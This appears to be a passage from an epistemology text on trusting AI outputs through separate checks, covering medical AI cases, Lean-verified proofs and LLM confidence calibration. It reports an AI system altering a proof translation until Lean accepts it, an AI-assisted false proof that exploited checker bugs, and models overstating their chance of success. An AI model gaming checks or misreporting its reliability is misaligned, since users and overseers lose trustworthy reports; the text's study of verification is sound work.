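Hardy could explain why Ramanujan went wrong about primes in particular. The behaviour of primes depends on the theory of functions of complex numbers, which Ramanujan had never learned. He had in effect ignored the part of the theory that makes the error grow. Someone who knew only his record with series and continued fractions would have had no reason to expect him to go wrong here. Even with a partial understanding of Ramanujan's methods, Hardy could have worked out which of the unproved results to check first.

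### Computational reliabilism

Scientists often rely on computer programs whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism for such cases in *Grounds for trust* (2019). On their view, researchers are justified in believing the results of a simulation if the simulation is reliable, and four things can support the claim that it is:

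- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis looks at whether results hold up when the model's assumptions change.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations provides a track record.
- Experts judge the model, although their judgement alone is weak support because it may be idiosyncratic.

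Durán and Formanek depart from ordinary reliabilism in one respect. A researcher can rely on a simulation without following its steps, but if she thinks a method of verification is reliable, she must be able to say why. For example, she should not trust a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated if its supposedly random starting positions come from a faulty random-number generator. Her reasons will need support too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

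Durán extended the theory to machine learning in 2025, with three types of "reliability indicator": the technical performance of algorithms, computer-based scientific practice, and the social construction of reliability. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) says the second type includes the use of established scientific theories and assessment by experts, and the third is how different communities come to accept a system. That paper calls the theory frequentist, but Durán says he prefers to think of reliability as a propensity to give true outputs, not merely a track record.

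Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces. They used about 1,850 photographs, roughly 730 of them of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Durán reports an accuracy of about 95%. The underlying figure is an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.954, which is the probability that the network would give a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal, not the share of people it classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

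Durán argues that this record does not justify believing that a person is a criminal, and he is surely right. But he argues this partly on the ground that Wu and Zhang reason in a circle, using the network's own functions to support its outputs. That charge seems mistaken. The labels did not come from the network, so the test, unlike Roxanne's, checked the outputs against an independent source.

Critics pointed out in 2017 that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly, so the network may have learned to detect expressions rather than criminality. The test also included an unrealistically high proportion of criminals. Suppose a system is wrong about 5% of criminals and 5% of everyone else, and the police use it on 10,000 people, including 100 criminals. It will pick out 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so only 16% of those it picks out will be criminals.

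Durán's indicators could help to expose such faults, but their role in justification is unclear. He defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time, and he says that the indicators "confer" reliability but does not explain how. Careful testing does not itself make a finished program more accurate, though it may lead someone to correct it. The indicators are easier to understand as the user's evidence of reliability, and some are better evidence than others. Many educated people once accepted that faces reveal character, so a community's acceptance is weak evidence unless its members have tested what they accept.

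### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argued that a medical system's accuracy matters more than anyone's ability to explain its outputs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before researchers understood how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong. London therefore puts more weight on carefully testing a system on its intended task. Durán and Karin Jongsma used computational reliabilism to reach a related conclusion in 2021, but added that a reliable output does not settle what a doctor ought to do.

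By contrast, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to understand from the start, since these are often as accurate as opaque ones.

A case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 shows why it can matter how a model reaches its predictions. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. But another model, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had treated these patients as low-risk and sent them home, they would have lost the care that had kept such patients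 alive. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use it.

More tests on the same records would not have revealed the danger, since the prediction was correct for those patients. London could reply that the proper test is a trial in which only some doctors use the system. Such a trial might well have found the problem, but only after doctors had sent some patients with asthma home. Someone reading the rules could find it before any patient was at risk.

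Tests in new places can reveal other faults even if nobody understands how the system works. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on other X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. To explain the drop, they had to examine what the network had learned. Networks could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly, and pneumonia was far more common in one of the two original systems than the other.

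Researchers can also use a mechanism to decide what to test. Durán describes how a team looked for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 using BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical papers and databases, and found baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A graph of the connections the system had found indicated that baricitinib might hinder the virus from entering cells and also reduce inflammation, whereas some other candidates seemed to do only part of this. That made baricitinib worth testing, but the theory behind the heart drugs had made them worth testing too. In the British RECOVERY trial, which reported its results in 2022, 514 of 4,148 hospital patients given baricitinib died within 28 days (12%), compared with 546 of 4,008 given only the usual care (14%).

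## True outputs picked out by a separate check

The search that found baricitinib did not have to be right about most of its candidates, because a trial could show whether a candidate worked. Dixon made a similar point about House, whose diagnoses are mostly wrong until a treatment confirms one. In both cases, an unreliable source produces possible answers and a separate check determines which ones to keep.

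### How a check changes the odds

Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are true. A checker accepts all the true answers and 1% of the false ones, which is 9 false answers. About 92% of the accepted answers (100 out of 109) are true. If the checker instead accepts 20% of the false answers, it accepts 180 of them, and only about 36% of the accepted answers (100 out of 280) are true.

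In general, let *g* be the proportion of the generator's answers that are true, *a* the proportion of true answers that the checker accepts, and *b* the proportion of false answers that it accepts. The probability that an accepted answer is true is

*ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

The check multiplies the odds that an answer is true by *a*/*b*. The odds here start at 1 to 9, and the first checker multiplies them by 100 but the second only by 5. Rejecting true answers does much less harm than accepting false ones. If the first checker accepted only half of the true answers, 85% of the accepted answers would still be true, though the generator would need nearly twice as many attempts to get one accepted.

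A process reliabilist can therefore give different verdicts on two people who use the same generator. Someone who believes all its answers is right 10% of the time, while someone who believes only those the check accepts is right 92% of the time.

These figures are for a mixed batch of questions, and trying one question repeatedly is riskier. If the generator cannot answer the question correctly, the better checker still has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of accepting at least one false answer in 100 independent attempts.

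### When generator and checker make the same mistakes

The value of *b* must come from the false answers this generator produces. Suppose that 300 of the 900 false answers result from a misconception the checker shares, and that it accepts all of those and 1% of the other 600. It then accepts 306 false answers, and only 25% of the answers it accepts are true. Someone who had tested the checker on a different generator's mistakes might have expected 92%.

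Shared mistakes are a danger when a language model judges its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high if the answer was its own. At those ratios, a checker that accepts 20% of other models' errors would accept between 37% and 68% of its own. In the example above, the share of accepted answers that are true would fall from 36% to between 14% and 23%.

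*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives actual counts for two older models that solved 500 mathematics problems and judged their own solutions.

| | Right before the check | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Right among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 59% | 266 of 295 | 70 of 205 | 79% |
| Larger model | 77% | 385 of 385 | 100 of 115 | 79% |

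The larger model was much better at solving the problems, but its check was almost worthless because it accepted nearly every solution. The smaller model's accepted solutions were just as reliable as the larger model's.

Models may accept their own errors partly because those errors are hard to see. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model tended to approve its own answers but readily rejected clearly wrong answers from other sources. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching errors in Gemini's.

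*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 generators with 15 checkers and found that stronger generators' errors are harder to detect. A better generator can therefore raise *b* as well as *g*. If *g* rose from 10% to 50% but *b* rose from 1% to 9%, accepted answers would be no more reliable than before.

### Checking the answer or the reasoning

Some answers are easy to check without knowing how anyone reached them. If a model factors 8,051 as 83 times 97, a user can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly reduces 13/34 to 1/4. Checking the answer is enough for someone who only wants to know what 16/64 is, but not for someone who plans to use the method again.

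If a theorem covers infinitely many cases, nobody can check them one by one, so the checker has to examine the proof. Language models can write proofs that look convincing but have a gap at a crucial point. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examined eight failed proofs by one model and attributed all eight failures to "premise smuggling", in which a proof relies on an important claim without justifying it. The smuggled claim and the theorem may both be true, but the proof doesn't establish the theorem.

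### What Lean guarantees

Mathematicians can avoid such gaps by writing a proof in a formal language that a computer can check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular system among mathematicians. A small program called the kernel checks every step, regardless of how persuasive the proof looks. A shared library called Mathlib supplies definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

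If the kernel is working properly, a proof that passes does prove the formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. Buzzard (2026), in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is true, but only because there are no such primes. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues gave a model 100 conjectures and discarded two of its answers because they were right only for the questions as written, not as intended.

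Sometimes the formal theorem is not the advertised one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those 290, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Even when the formal theorem states the intended result, its proof may differ from the written proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. An AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so a successful check doesn't guarantee that the written argument is sound.

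### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable version. Alpöge explained that a written version had passed 250,000 pages and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof.

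A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

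On the day of Alpöge's release, a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, also appeared online. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in Masullo's proof within hours. If those readers were right, Masullo reached a true conclusion by an argument that does not prove it.

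### Errors in the enormous theorem

Human mathematicians had also relied on a faulty argument for a true theorem in the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof that the list of these groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

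*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that most of the errors the formalization exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but that 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification of finite simple groups depends. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that Axiom found counterexamples to a claim used in the theorem's 1986 proof. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way.

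For 40 years, then, mathematicians had believed a true theorem because of a flawed proof. Their belief was plausibly justified, since published proofs that experts have studied usually have true conclusions. It is more doubtful that they knew the theorem, because the proof they relied on contained a false step.

The statement of Axiom's theorem is harder to check than that of the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard points out that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and that he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks Axiom's proof in code is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

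The proof could have failed, unlike Roxanne's use of her fuel gauge to test itself. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the claim that the list was complete would have been false, and no valid proof of it could exist. But if a definition was too broad and let extra groups on, the claim would be weaker and might still be provable. The proof is therefore good evidence against the first kind of mistake but not the second, which someone would have to look for by reading the definitions.

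### Whether distrust still matters after the check

If a check is good enough, the generator's competence hardly matters. Suppose only one answer in 1,000 is true. If a checker accepts every true answer and 1% of the false ones, about 9% of the answers it accepts are true. If it instead accepts only one false answer in a million, 99.9% of them are true. The user is then in the same position as the pilot's colleague who does the fuel calculation herself and no longer needs to worry about whether his brain is working properly.

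If the generator might be looking for weaknesses in the checker, *b* would be higher. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. It was invalid, but Lean's kernel and an older version of an independent checker called nanoda both accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two programs. Two checkers that each accept 1% of false proofs would together accept only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but this calculation doesn't apply when someone is searching for a false proof that both accept.

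After this episode, Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the other kernel bugs found in a search with a specialised AI system. This is a good reason to keep using a second checker, though one without such bugs would be better.

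Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, supervised Claude in building the proof checker con-leche. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, assuming that set theory is consistent. Lean's own kernel checked that proof, so con-leche isn't a completely independent test of Lean. The compiler that turns con-leche's code into a running program could also have a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) therefore recommends also using con-ron, a version in another programming language, which is very unlikely to have the same bug. Both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

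In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. A user who distrusts an AI system's motives still has good reason to use several up-to-date checkers and to read the theorem statement carefully.

### Credit for a checked proof

Alpöge says he chose the approach and guided Claude to the right setting, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Both seem to deserve credit for finding the proof, if an AI system can deserve credit at all. On Riggs's theory, that depends on whether Claude is an agent to whom we can attribute an outcome. Axiom's project page lists 31 contributors, all people, although AI agents wrote the code.

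Someone can find a proof without establishing that it is correct. Greco asked why someone has a true belief rather than a false one. If a generator is usually wrong, its abilities explain why there was a true answer to find, but the check explains why the user ended up with that answer rather than a false one. Much of the credit for the user being right therefore belongs to the people who built and ran the checkers.

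The user can earn some credit too. Someone who believed Alpöge's proof before anyone had checked it would have been right, but would deserve less credit than someone who waited a day for the results. The person who waited doesn't have to understand the proof, just as Morris doesn't have to know Chicago, but should know roughly what the checks rule out.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that understanding rather than answers is the main goal of academic mathematics. Sanderson proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that people receive academic credit for original and compelling explanations, much as they traditionally have for proofs. Most of that credit is still available for the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's working guide of 22 November, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265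 pages long and still relies on thirteen assumptions that it does not fully prove.

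## How stated confidence is compared with actual success

A proof checker can judge a language model's answer only after the model has produced it. Anyone deciding which problems to give the model needs some idea beforehand of how likely it is to succeed, and one way to get this is to ask the model for an estimate. Many answers also have no reliable checker, so a user may want the model's estimate of how likely they are to be correct.

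A single probability estimate is hard to fault, because something with a 70% chance of success still fails 30% of the time. Researchers therefore compare many stated probabilities with the results. Confidence is calibrated if claims made with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. It discriminates if it tends to be higher for successes than for failures. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) defines overconfidence as average confidence minus the success rate.

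### Three quiz players

Suppose three people each answer 100 quiz questions and get 60 right. Ivy says she is 60% sure of every answer. Olga says she is 90% sure of each answer she gets right and 80% sure of each one she gets wrong. Nina is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% sure of the other 50, of which 15 are right.

Ivy is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of her answers to believe. Wang, Luo and colleagues use a forecaster like her in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Olga, whose numbers come from *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated. Someone who noticed her pattern could pick out every right answer, but taking her numbers literally would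 lead them to expect 86 right answers instead of 60. Nina is calibrated and also discriminates, though not perfectly.

Averaged over many cases, the Brier score used earlier for Dina's credences is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of cases, *p*ᵢ is the probability stated for case *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

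To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the cases into bands of similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and success, giving larger bands more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*c*ₖ − *s*ₖ|

Band *k* contains *n*ₖ cases, with average confidence *c*ₖ and success rate *s*ₖ.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the same measure as the AUC of Wu and Zhang's network, applied here to stated confidence. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Halving every stated probability would leave the AUROC unchanged because it depends only on their order.

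| | Ivy | Olga | Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.262 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |

Olga's ECE is larger than her overconfidence because she is too sure of her wrong answers and not quite sure enough of her right ones. The two gaps add up in the ECE (0.32 + 0.06) but partly cancel in the overconfidence (0.32 − 0.06). Her Brier score is worse than Ivy's, even though Ivy cannot tell her own right answers from her wrong ones at all.

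### Honest forecasts and flattering ones

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. His score has this property. If the true chance of rain is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. In an example from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best to say 30% every time, for a score of 0.21. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately.)

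A forecaster can sometimes get a better ECE by being less informative. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes many events whose true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows each probability exactly and states it will almost never state the same number twice. If every number has its own band, each band contains a single event, which either happens or doesn't, so the gap between the stated probability and the outcome is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE close to zero. Wider bands reduce this problem, but they make the result depend on the researcher's choice of bands.

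A forecaster can score well on both calibration and discrimination and still not help a user choose between competing answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulated forecaster that sets its confidence by how hard each question actually is and ignores the answer. It gets a perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, but it would give a right and a wrong answer to the same question equal confidence.

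### Bias and sensitivity

Psychologists who study metacognition, people's ability to judge their own thinking, draw the same distinction in different terms. Fleming and Lau call a general tendency to report high confidence metacognitive bias, and the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. Olga has a strong bias and perfect sensitivity. To measure the two separately, researchers need a confidence rating for each answer. Someone who rates their memory as 9 out of 10 and then does badly on a test may be reluctant to give themselves a low rating, or unable to tell when their memory fails.

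The Brier score depends on both. Fleming and Lau describe a way to split it into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration − resolution

Outcome variance is the success rate times the failure rate, and is largest when the success rate is 50%. Calibration here is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate across the bands, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the success rates in the bands differ from the overall rate. All three players have an outcome variance of 0.24. Ivy's calibration and resolution are both zero, so Ivy's score is 0.24. Nina's score is 0.24 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.15, and Olga's is 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262.

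Sensitivity also depends on how good a person is at the task. Someone who guesses at random between two options cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. A low AUROC may therefore reflect a hard task rather than poor self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau recommend comparing a person's sensitivity with that of an ideal judge who has the same information. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend the same for language models. The method is for tasks with two possible answers, so it does not apply directly to writing proofs.

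### One hundred open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used the Brier score, ECE and AUROC to study ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They asked it for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes such as soap films. They asked it to choose problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, half of them little known and half moderately well known.

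The model finished the list on 12 August 2026 and, for each problem, stated its chance of finding a complete proof or counterexample. It then worked on the problems until 1 September. It could search the web and run calculations, and several copies of it worked in parallel as researchers and reviewers.

Khaitan and colleagues accepted a solution only after a separate copy of the model had checked it, and they later had all the solutions written in Lean. To check that the Lean statements matched the conjectures, one model translated the statements back into English and another compared the translations with the original conjectures. This exposed errors in two early drafts. The Lean proofs of the nine solutions that counted assume some geometric facts or formulas, mostly because Mathlib does not yet cover the theory behind them. If one of these assumptions were false, the model would have solved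 fewer problems and been even more overconfident.

The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight were already solved when the model gave its forecasts. The model had solved two of them while preparing the list, and other people had published solutions to the other six. Three did not state a clear true-or-false question. The last two were the ones mentioned earlier, which the model had answered only as written. In one, the wording allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the equation true of every function.

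Of the remaining 87 problems, the model solved 9. Other people solved 3 after the forecasts, and these count as failures for the model. Its average stated probability of success was 0.617, which would mean solving about 54 problems, but its actual success rate was 0.103.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
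| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |

The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of problems in each band:

(42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 ≈ 0.513

Because the model was overconfident in every band, no gaps cancel, and the ECE is the same as its overconfidence.

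The model's Brier score was 0.351. Always saying 50% would have scored a better 0.25, since the distance from the result is always 0.5. The model averaged about 0.10 on the 9 problems it solved and about 0.38 on the 78 others, where it could not do better than 0.25 because it never stated a probability below 50%. Splitting the score by bands gives 0.093 + 0.267 − 0.010 = 0.350, with the small difference from 0.351 due to grouping. The 0.267 measures poor calibration, which accounts for most of the score. Always saying 10.3% would have scored 0.093, though nobody knew that success rate in advance.

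Khaitan and colleagues found that the model's confidence was often too high because it treated a promising reduction as a proof. Its highest forecast among the 87 problems was 90%, for a problem that it only reduced to inequalities it could not prove.

### Choosing problems by stated confidence

The AUROC was 0.714. This means that if we pair each of the 9 solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones, the solved problem had the higher forecast in about 71% of the 702 pairs, counting ties as half. The average forecast was 70% for solved problems and about 61% for unsolved ones.

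Suppose a mathematician had time to try only 17 of the 87 problems. A random choice would include, on average, fewer than two that the model solved. The 17 with forecasts of at least 75% included four. Choosing by forecast is a useful improvement, but the model did not solve the other 13, and the mathematician would have missed five that it did solve.

The evidence for this ranking is weak because it depends on nine successes, some of them closely related. One argument settled two problems about magnetic fields, and another method settled three problems about the singularities of surfaces, so the nine successes came from about six groups of problems. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole groups of related problems, using all 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts. The 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected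 by chance.

The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger. The 95% interval for the success rate is 5.5% to 18.5%. This interval assumes that the problems are independent, but even if they are related, it would have to be far wider to reach 61.7%. The exclusions make little difference, since the ECE is 0.494 on the full list of 100.

The study also doesn't record how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked longer on the problems it ranked highly, its ranking could look better than it was. It is also unclear how much working time the forecasts assumed. The request mentioned one or two sessions, while the original list of problems assumed several weeks of work. If the forecasts assumed more time than the model got, that could explain part of the gap between its forecasts and its results.

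The way the model chose the problems may also have increased its overconfidence. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a list of problems it rates at 50% or more will include many it overrated and leave out many it underrated. The study has no forecasts below 50%, so it cannot show whether the model recognizes problems that are beyond it. If a mathematician brings the model a problem of their own and the model estimates a 20% chance of solving it, these results don't help the mathematician interpret that number.

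## How well language models predict their own success

The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested had picked conjectures it predicted it would settle. In most other studies, researchers choose the tasks and ask a model for its confidence before it starts, partway through, or after it has answered. Several studies have found that a model's confidence becomes less accurate as it sees more of its own work.

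### Early studies

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trace much of this research to Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, who in 2022 distinguished the probability that an answer the model has given is true from the probability that the model knows the answer. They found that larger models could estimate these probabilities usefully if the question had the right format. In the same year, Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained a model to express its uncertainty in words. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) found that for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence could be better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities for their answers. Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, but that calibration tended to improve as models became more capable. Later studies moved from short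 answers to long tasks, such as repairing software, and to decisions where failure is costly. They still find overconfidence, but their results differ on whether more capable models are less overconfident.

### Whether an answer is right

Michael and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy for 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. The models answered trivia, science questions, logic puzzles and reading-comprehension questions, and also judged ready-made answers, about half of them false. For multiple-choice questions, they reasoned step by step and gave a probability for each option. Across all the question sets, their average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They tended to be overconfident about the logic puzzles and the ready-made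 answers, but all except the smallest model were underconfident on the science and reading questions.

The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the subject. For example, a model is told that a man has reached the age of 80, and it must guess his age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 20, 10, 5 or 1 years of the truth. The true probabilities were calculated from US life tables. As the margin widened from 1 year to 20, the models' average confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

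The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than in ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval results | Average confidence | Average probability of being right | ECE | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed ages about equally well. The reasoning models were better only at estimating how likely their guesses were to be right. Claude Haiku 3, the worst calibrated of the chat models, averaged 79.8% confidence, and its confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

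LifeEval is an unusual test, however, because the margin of error makes the difficulty obvious and a model may have seen the life tables in training. A model can do well on it by estimating how much lifespans vary, without being able to spot mistakes in its own reasoning. The researchers also dropped 54 responses in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe", which may have removed some of the most cautious answers.

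*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. The models had no way of looking up some of the answers, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The best models were underconfident on these questions. They usually gave their answers a probability of about 25%, as if choosing at random, but were right considerably more often. The hard-easy effect may therefore depend on whether a model can detect that a question is hard.

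Someone who guessed at random on every question and always gave 25% as the chance of being right would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367.

Two studies from September 2026 include newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after they answered questions as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90. In one condition, the 123 answers in this range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. At that level of confidence, we would expect about 2 wrong answers, but there were 21. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings were more spread out.

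*TCSAlgBench* (2026) gave models 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science and asked them to state their confidence while writing each proof. A separate verifier accepted or rejected the proofs. The study measured calibration with a metric similar to ECE that gives more weight to large gaps. The verifier accepted 18.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs at the model's highest effort setting, where its calibration error was 10.8 percentage points. A version of the same model was overconfident by 51 percentage points about the open conjectures. It had chosen those conjectures itself and gave its forecasts before starting work, and either difference might explain the gap.

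Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2 points on these problems, but the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs. *TCSAlgBench* warns that the low error may mean only that the model had little confidence in any of its proofs. Such confidence, like that of Ivy, the quiz player, would not help anyone find the few correct proofs.

### Forecasts before starting

For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. In a separate run, the models attempted the tasks. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were somewhat better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from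 those they would not.

The gap between predicted and actual success can be wider on larger tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. The researchers asked for estimates before, during and after each task. The estimates made beforehand tended to distinguish successes from failures better than those from an ordinary review of the finished work, even though the agents had less information at that stage, but the differences were not always significant. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

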